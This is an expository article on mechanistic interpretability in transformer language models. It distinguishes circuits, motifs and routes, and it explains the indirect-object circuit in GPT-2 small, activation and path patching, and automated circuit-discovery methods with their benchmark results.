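# Circuits, motifs and routes in transformer language models

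## The transformer as a computational graph, and three meanings of "circuit"

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the algorithm a neural network uses to turn an input into an output, working from the network's weights and internal activity. Much of it concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Researchers use the word "circuit" for the parts of a model that do some piece of its computation, but they use it in three senses. It can mean a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour across a collection of prompts, a type of mechanism that appears in many models, or the path the computation took on a single prompt. Evidence for a claim about one kind of circuit is often poor evidence for a claim about another.

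The literature often uses two small tasks as examples. In indirect object identification, the model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses this task because it is ordinary English but a simple rule solves it: predict the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Its prompts come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. In the other task, the model completes a repeated sequence by predicting B after A B ... A. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", which the model should continue with "urs", the fragment that followed "D" the first time.

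### How a transformer computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model is tiny by present standards, but much of the work on circuits has used it.

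The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), which also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each consisting of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each block computes new vectors and adds them to the existing ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token position the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. A component "reads" from it by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a result. What one component writes stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it, so a component in layer 9 can directly use what another wrote in layer 0.

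Attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer, 144 in all. The computation of a head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines where the head looks: at position i it compares the stream there with the stream at every position j up to and including i, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head copies from those positions. With x(i) for the stream at position i,

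A(i, j) = softmax over j of [ x(i) · QK · x(j)ᵀ / √d ]

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · x(j) · OV

where QK and OV are matrices that the model learned in training and d is the size of the head's query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small. Since 64 is far less than 768, a head reads and writes only a small subspace of the stream, and two heads can easily use different subspaces and never interact.

An MLP works on each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. In the sentence about the drink, only attention can bring the name "Mary" to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The output of a transformer with no layers depends only on the current token, so the best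 it can learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### From a sum to a graph

Because every component adds its output to the stream, the final vector at the last position is the embedding plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The model multiplies this vector by one more matrix, the unembedding W_U, to get the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out as

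logits = embedding · W_U + Σ (head outputs · W_U) + Σ (MLP outputs · W_U)

so that one can read off how much each head contributed directly to the score of "Mary". There is a small catch. The model rescales the stream before it computes the logits, and the split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed at its value in that run. A larger difficulty is that the direct contribution leaves out everything a head does by way of later components. A head that never writes "Mary" itself may still determine where another head looks for it.

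Every component, not just the logits, takes the same kind of sum as its input, which makes the model a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats the heads and MLPs as nodes, draws an edge wherever the output of one can enter the input of another, and counts 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. One gets this number by adding a node for the embedding and one for the logits, for a total of 158 nodes, and giving each head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. There are then 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. A head's three inputs are worth separating because an earlier head that alters a later head's queries or keys changes where the later head attends, while one that alters its values changes what the later head moves.

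A path through this graph runs from a token to the output, passing through some components and bypassing the others. A model with two attention layers of one head each has four paths: one that bypasses both heads, one through each head alone, and one through both in turn. Counted the same way, GPT-2 small has 26¹² paths, or nearly 10¹⁷, even without distinguishing the three inputs of a head. That is too many to inspect one by one, so most methods score nodes or edges instead.

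The architecture permits 32,491 edges, but how many of them carry anything notable has to be measured. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate edges between heads, or under 4 per cent, passed a statistical test that allows for about one false discovery in twenty. Linked heads were a median of five layers apart, against four for all eligible pairs, so they are not mostly neighbours. This is expected if the stream preserves what early heads write. The map describes the model as a whole, so an edge in it may not matter for a given task.

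So far the graph has one node per component. But a head runs at every token position, and it may do something useful at only one of them. We can therefore unroll the graph, giving each component a separate node at each position and drawing edges between positions wherever attention connects them. The unrolled graph is much larger, and its size depends on the length of the prompt.

Circuits are usually defined on the smaller graph, largely because prompts in a dataset differ in length and wording, so "position 7" has no constant meaning across them. But if an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, summing over positions can make it look unimportant. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked the edges of GPT-2 small for indirect object identification with two methods, one that allows this cancellation and one that prevents it. The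 top 1 per cent of the two rankings differed in 17.1 per cent of their edges, compared with only 3.9 per cent for rankings by a single method on different subsets of the data. Wang and colleagues had avoided the problem by using pairs of a head and a token position as nodes and matching positions across templates by hand, according to roles such as the second mention of the subject. A single prompt needs no such matching, and work on routes normally uses the unrolled graph. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) swap the nodes and edges of this graph, so that each node is the state of the residual stream at one position and depth, and the heads and MLPs are the edges.

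### The basic experiments

Most experiments on these graphs start from a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from it as little as possible but does not elicit it. For the sentence about Mary and John, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as answers. One can also replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John", or replace all the names. For the repeated sequence, one can simply change the first A to another token. Each pair exposes only components that respond to the difference between its two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts can reveal components that process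 which politician is named, but not those that make the answer a country, since they do the same work in both prompts.

Researchers commonly measure the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the correct token's score minus that of a chosen wrong token, here logit("Mary") − logit("John"). Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the correct name scoring higher in 99.3 per cent of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name's probability averaged only 49 per cent because the model also assigns probability to other continuations, which is one reason the logit difference is more informative.

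Ablation removes a component's information and leaves the rest of the model running. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy, so they replaced each output with its mean over sentences of the same template that contained three unrelated names. The mean still carries what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name appears at this point, but not which name it is or that one name occurred twice. A third version substitutes the component's output on another input, such as the corrupted prompt.

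Activation patching is the general form of that substitution. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model. The first run, on the clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), stores the activations of the components. The second, on the corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"), records the output. The third repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the activation of one component with its stored clean value, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If "Paris" now gains on "Rome", the component carried information that matters for the answer. The usual score is

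(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean behaviour in full. Doing this for each head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, which asks a different question and can give a different answer.

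### How "circuit" came to mean three things

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, originally defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. This definition does not depend on a dataset or a task. A feature is a neuron, or a combination of neurons, that responds to something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. Olah and colleagues found that the weights from simple curve detectors to a more sophisticated one were positive along the shape of a curve, and they worked out the algorithm from those weights. They also borrowed the term "circuit motif" from systems biology for abstract patterns that recur in many circuits, and suspected that studying motifs might eventually prove more important than studying individual circuits.

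Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers, still relying on weights but changing the unit of analysis. Their "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are products of matrices that belong to one attention head, extended to the tokens at either end. A year later, Wang and colleagues used "circuit" for the subgraph responsible for some behaviour, with attention heads as the nodes, and noted that this was coarser than the 2020 definition. The difference seems to me to be more than coarseness, because a claim about a behaviour is also a claim about a distribution of prompts, which the earlier definitions did not need.

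According to Rai and colleagues, later authors widened the term further, from connected features to connected components and then to information flow in general. Researchers who study the same tasks still use the term differently. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour, and note that earlier papers define the graph, the task and faithfulness in different ways. Heimersheim and Nanda say that they and many others typically claim only to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one.

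Giving each meaning its own name removes some of the confusion. A circuit is a sparse subgraph that still reproduces a behaviour over a dataset when everything outside it is ablated. A motif is a type of mechanism, defined by its algorithm and wiring, that can have instances in different heads, tasks and models. A route is the part of the graph that carried the computation for one prediction on one input. It is also called a prompt-specific circuit, a query circuit or an attribution graph.

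| Term | What it is a property of | How researchers find it | What would refute a claim about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | A model's behaviour on a dataset | Patch or ablate nodes and edges over many prompts, keep those that matter, then run the model with only these intact | The behaviour changes once everything outside the circuit is gone |
| Motif | A family of mechanisms | Work out an algorithm from weights and attention patterns, then look for it in other heads, tasks and models | The supposed instances do not follow the algorithm on new inputs, or lack the wiring |
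| Route | One prediction on one input | Trace back from the output of a single run, keeping the largest contributions at each step | Interventions on the route leave that prediction unchanged, or the prediction depends on something outside it |

The same head can belong to a circuit in all three senses. GPT-2 small contains induction heads, which complete repeated sequences by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Wang and colleagues found that some of these heads are also part of the circuit for indirect object identification, where their output helps to signal that "John" has already appeared. Knowing the motif would not have been enough to predict that role, and neither the motif nor the role shows whether the computation for a particular sentence ran through those heads.

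Circuits and routes can also differ and both be correct. When Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for indirect object identification, they recovered most of the heads in the known circuit, plus several heads that were on nearly every route but not in the circuit. These extra heads dropped out when they compared the routes with those for corrupted prompts. Patching did not pick them out because they contribute similarly to both prompts in a pair, while a route includes everything that contributed to the prediction, even if it does the same for many other prompts.

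## Circuits: the smallest subgraph that reproduces a behaviour

To run a circuit on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues write this out for edges. Let z(u) be the output of node u in the current run, z′(u) its output on the corrupted prompt, and i(u,v) a switch that is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Node v then receives

input(v) = Σᵤ [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

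If the circuit contains every edge, this is the ordinary run on the clean prompt, and if it contains no edges, it is the run on the corrupted prompt. When the circuit contains only some of the edges, z(u) is u's output in the current run, not its stored clean value, so corruption in some of a node's inputs also affects the output it sends to later nodes.

A circuit is usually defined as the smallest subgraph that keeps behaviour under this substitution close to the full model's. Both "close" and "smallest" are hard to define precisely. The best-known example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, shows why. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position.

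### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", its heads work at three positions: the word "went" after the first "John", the second "John", and the final "to". The table lists the heads roughly in order of computation. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

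| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the earlier "John" stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | that "John" is a repeat, and where it stood |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
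| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", which raises its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary", which lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | names, in varying proportions | little, unless the name movers are missing |

Two groups of heads detect the repeated name. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads attend to "went" instead, which they can identify only because the previous-token heads have marked it as the word that followed "John". The evidence for these roles comes mainly from patching and attention patterns. Wang and colleagues say they did not check the duplicate-token heads' weight matrices.

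The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry the result to the end of the sentence. There it enters the queries of the name movers and lowers their attention to "John". This signal has two parts, one for the name itself and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. With the position signal inverted, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With only the name signal inverted, it was still 1.77. A simple sum fits all six combinations that they tried, with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

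logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. The model relies more on where the repeated name stood than on which name it was.

With "John" suppressed, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by passing names through each head's output-value matrix. For all three name movers, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers lower the input name's score just as reliably. It is unclear why a model would learn to lower the score of the right answer, but Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against large losses when the name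 movers are wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over, an example of the self-repair discussed in the next section. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers. Wang and colleagues included heads whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2 per cent, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

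The count of 26 heads leaves out the MLPs, which stay intact in every test. Ablating the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the others together brings it down to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between positions but leaves most of what happens within a position unexplained.

If the model works by discarding repeated names, as this account holds, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the subject from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. An extra mention of "John" there instead lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues add that one could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, and that their analysis does not fully explain what the S-inhibition heads do on them.

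### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference over the dataset when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) that of the full model. A circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance. Later work more often reports a ratio, (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), where ∅ is the empty circuit. It is 1 when the circuit matches the model and 0 when it does no better than the fully corrupted run.

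A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still omit a component that can produce the behaviour on its own. Suppose a toy model's logit difference is 4 if head A or head B is intact, and 0 if neither is. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, and no smaller circuit would be. But deleting A reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 and leaves the full model's at 4, because B is still intact. Anyone who knew only about {A} would expect this deletion to break the full model.

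Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit and the model to remain alike when both lose the same parts. A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of C,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small, where C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K. In the toy model {A} fails: with K = {A} the circuit scores 0 and the model 4. The circuit {A, B} passes for all four of its subsets.

Yet deleting A from {A, B} changes nothing, and neither does deleting B, so a test of one head at a time would find both superfluous. The minimality criterion allows for this. It requires, for every head v in C, that there be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

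|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. With K = {B}, deleting A takes the logit difference from 4 to 0, so A counts as needed, but only once B is gone. A third head that did nothing would score 0 whatever K was. Minimality in this sense excludes irrelevant heads and keeps redundant ones, which is why the complete circuit here has twice as many heads as the smallest faithful one.

A full test of completeness would try every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in all. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built greedily to maximise the discrepancy. The random subsets and whole classes gave small discrepancies, but the greedy search found a discrepancy of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and it is hard to say what it lacks because the worst subsets mix heads from several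 classes.

The circuit does better on minimality. For every head, there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head after K changes the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the original. The size of this change varies greatly between heads. Removing head 0.1 after the other two duplicate-token heads lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Removing the backup head 9.0 lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.41, even with the best K that Wang and colleagues report.

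They also compared their circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which has no negative or backup name movers and only two heads each from the duplicate-token and induction classes. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit. So the best-known circuit in the field is not the smallest subgraph that reproduces its behaviour, and half of its heads are there for completeness. Random and class-wise ablations easily show that the 13-head circuit is incomplete. Under greedy search the two circuits do about equally badly, so the additional heads only partly provide the completeness they were included for.

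### Pruning edge by edge

Wang and colleagues worked back from the logits by hand, using path patching, which replaces a head's output only where a chosen later component reads it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm named ACDC. It starts with the full graph G as its working graph H and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it tries the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge for good if

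D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model and those of the subgraph, averaged over the prompts. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

One test case was the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. An earlier manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the circuit from that study.

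The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. After 30,000 deletions the divergence could in principle be nearly 30,000 times τ, so one still has to measure the final circuit's faithfulness. The order of the tests can also affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment. In the toy model, ACDC deletes whichever of A and B it tests first, because the other is enough to maintain the output. It then has to keep that one, so the circuit it returns is faithful and as small as possible but incomplete.

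The choice of corrupted prompts also matters. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both with corrupted activations, but recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it set activations to zero instead. They conclude that the method is not robust.

### Estimating every edge at once

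ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tries, which is slow for GPT-2 small and impractical for much larger models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges, a method now known as edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of the edge from u to v is

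score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∂L/∂input(v)

where L is the metric, such as the logit difference, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The score multiplies the change in the activation by the rate at which the metric responds to that change, which is a first-order estimate of the effect of patching. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the scores for every edge. One then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

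Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with manually found circuits: indirect objects, greater-than, and Python docstring completion. EAP recovered the known edges better on two of the tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. EAP's success is surprising because its attribution scores are poor estimates of the true patching effects. On the Python task, the scores correlated only weakly with those effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to overstate them by about a factor of two. A rough ranking seems to be enough to separate the few edges that matter from the thousands that do not. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

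A gradient only measures the effect of small changes to the clean run, and the metric may be flat there, as it is in the toy model. If a and b are 1 when heads A and B are intact and 0 when they are ablated, the logit difference in all four cases is 4(a + b − ab). Its derivative with respect to a is 4(1 − b), which is 0 when B is intact. EAP therefore gives both heads a score of 0, and so does exact patching of one head at a time. If the metric is KL divergence, EAP gives every edge a score of 0, because KL divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched run and its gradient there is zero.

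Hanna and colleagues addressed this by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt. In their method, EAP with integrated gradients or EAP-IG, the score is

score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂input(v), taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

for k from 1 to m, where x and x′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. They use m = 5, so the method costs about five times as much as EAP. Suppose that in the toy model a and b both rise evenly from 0 to 1 along the way. The gradient for A is then 4(1 − k/5) at step k, which averages to 1.6 and approaches 2 as the steps become finer. B gets the same. Each head thus receives about half the credit for the total of 4, and a search based on these scores would keep both.

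EAP-IG's improvement over EAP varies across real tasks. Hanna and colleagues ran six tasks on GPT-2 small and measured the circuits' faithfulness rather than their overlap with known circuits. For subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, removing the heads that had no inputs left the circuits empty. EAP had missed an edge that EAP-IG found, from the embedding to the first MLP, and almost everything else depends on that edge. For indirect objects, with logit difference as the metric, neither method's circuits got above a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

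Another family of methods learns which edges to keep. Each edge gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that blends its clean activation with an uninformative one, and gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise something like

D(G ‖ masked model) + λ · (sum of the masks)

Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 at the end gives the circuit, and the weight λ controls its size. Because the masks change together, the method can in principle find edges that matter only in combination. It needs a new training run for every behaviour and a lot of memory. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tried to avoid these separate runs by using reinforcement learning to train a single policy to prune edges for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. The frozen policy then found circuits for seven new behaviours, although Khadka reports that a separate search for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits and takes less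 computation.

### How good are the circuits?

The oldest test is whether a method recovers a circuit that people found by hand, and scores on this test are now high. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that splits every activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, then follows both through the model without gradients. In seconds, it ranks the heads of the manual circuits above other heads with an average area under the ROC curve of 97 per cent. This is the chance that a randomly chosen head from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

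A high score shows agreement with earlier researchers, and the circuit for indirect objects, one of the standard references, fails its own completeness test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore rely mainly on faithfulness. They use the ratio defined above, written f, and measure it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. With k for the proportion of edges kept, they compute

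CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) favours methods for finding components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how closely a circuit matches the model's behaviour, including where the model's own components hurt its performance; 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit for identifying indirect objects, so that results could be compared with a correct circuit, which is usually unavailable.

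| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) | Known circuit (area under ROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
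| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | too much memory | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, the version Hanna and colleagues proposed, did best on average across tasks and models, with the other gradient methods and learned masks close behind. On GPT-2 small, the top methods are nearly perfect and hard to tell apart. On the science questions, plain EAP came out ahead, but the ranking is less clear. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs did badly throughout, because keeping a node adds all of its outgoing edges to the circuit's size. Information flow routes do not use a corrupted prompt, so a test based on contrasts between prompts does not suit them.

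The weak results for exact patching are surprising, since the gradient methods exist only to approximate it. Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the results. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. EAP has the same limitation and still did much better on two of the three models where both ran. On the model with a known circuit, even the best method scored well below perfect.

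Later work has mostly refined these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the benchmark, combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer thirteen discovery algorithms in one library and recommend EAP-IG as the default. They also warn that changing the type of ablation used for scoring can reverse the ranking of methods. MIB's ranking therefore holds for ablation with corrupted prompts and may not carry over to mean or zero ablation.

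### What "minimal" means in practice

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest faithful circuit. The graph of GPT-2 small has 2³²⁴⁹¹ subgraphs, one for every choice of edges, which is too many to check. A clever algorithm might avoid checking most of them, but probably no efficient algorithm works in every case. Suppose each prompt has its own list of heads, and the model gets the prompt right whenever at least one head on that list is intact. The smallest circuit that gets every prompt right is then the smallest set of heads that includes at least one from every list. Finding this set is called the hitting set problem, and computer scientists have proved it NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and most experts doubt that one exists. This argument concerns the worst case, and the problem may well be easier for trained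 models, but there is no guarantee that it is.

Pruning can miss the smallest circuit even in a tiny example. Suppose head A suffices for two kinds of prompt, head B for only the first and head C for only the second. If the search tries deleting A first, it removes A, because B and C together cover both kinds. It then cannot delete B or C, so it ends with two heads. Both pass any test of necessity within the circuit, although A alone would have been enough.

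Researchers settle for circuits that are small at a chosen threshold. The threshold is τ in ACDC, and λ serves the same purpose for learned masks. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1 to 2 per cent of the model's edges and recover at least 85 per cent of its performance. Requiring 95 per cent would generally have given larger circuits for the same behaviours. Mueller and colleagues average over circuit sizes so that the ranking of methods does not depend on this choice.

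Even with the threshold fixed, a circuit's size depends on how well the search went. For prompts of the form "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is", Khadka's frozen policy returned a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83. After brief further training on that behaviour, it returned a circuit of 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.92. The larger circuit was therefore far from minimal, and a circuit with fewer than 290 edges might do just as well.

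## Activation patching: testing whether chosen heads and MLPs implement a behaviour

After a discovery method returns a candidate circuit, researchers mostly use activation patching to test whether the model uses those components. They patch single components, then the connections between them, and finally everything outside or inside the circuit at once. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for components, from confirmatory patching, which checks a finished hypothesis. For exploration, they recommend a small change between the clean and corrupted prompts, which helps narrow down what a component tracks. Prompts used to confirm a circuit should vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

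### Single components: noising and denoising

The Eiffel Tower example used denoising, which inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether that activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

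An effect from noising a head does not imply an effect from denoising it, or vice versa. In the toy model from the previous section, the logit difference is 4 if at least one of heads A and B is intact. Noising A has no effect, because B still has its clean activation, but denoising A restores the full 4. In a model that needs both heads, noising A removes the logit difference, and denoising A alone has no effect.

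| Experiment | Logit difference if either head is enough | Logit difference if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Noise A alone, or B alone | 4 | 0 |
| Denoise A alone, or B alone | 4 | 0 |
| Noise both | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise both | 4 | 4 |

Noising heads one at a time would miss both heads when either is enough for the behaviour, and denoising them one at a time would miss both when the model needs the two together. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates. Backup heads resemble an OR gate, and a head that depends on an earlier one can resemble an AND gate. Nobody knows beforehand which kind a model contains, so it makes sense to patch in both directions. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, so their advice on methods may not fully apply to noising.

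Denoising a late component can restore the answer even if that component doesn't do the whole task. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising restores the answer only at the neuron, because the head's output is useless without "Peace". The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit through which all the relevant information passes, but reveals little about the components upstream.

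Patching can make a component look decisive when ablation makes it look dispensable, even if the components' contributions simply add up. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a model's decision can flip under every single-component patch but under no single-component ablation. Suppose two components contribute −0.5 each to a total of −1, and the sign of the total determines the decision. Removing either component leaves −0.5, so the decision stands. If each component would contribute +1 on another input, patching that value into either one changes the total to +0.5 and flips the decision.

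The size of an effect also depends on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but warn that it can produce false positives. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. Probabilities can distort effect sizes because adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. With accuracy, only the component that pushes the right answer into first place appears to matter.

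### Connections: path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every component that reads from it, directly or indirectly. Suppose head A affects the output and a later head B reads from A. A's whole effect may pass through B, or A may act on the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens that effect. Patching A and B as whole components gives the same results in both cases. Path patching distinguishes the two cases by letting the change reach only a chosen receiver.

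Wang and colleagues introduced the technique for attention heads. To measure how far S-inhibition head 8.6 affects the queries of the name movers, for example, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and store its activations.
2. Do the same for a sentence with three unrelated names.
3. Run the original sentence again with the output of 8.6 from step 2. Freeze all other attention heads at their values from step 1, but recompute the MLPs and the layer norms, which rescale the stream. Save the queries that the name movers would now have.
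4. Run the original sentence once more with nothing frozen, insert the saved queries into the name movers, and recompute everything after them.

The fall in the logit difference in step 4, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, measures the strength of the connection. Freezing the other heads stops the change from reaching the name movers through a third head. The change can still pass through MLPs, so a "direct" connection here means one with no other attention head in between.

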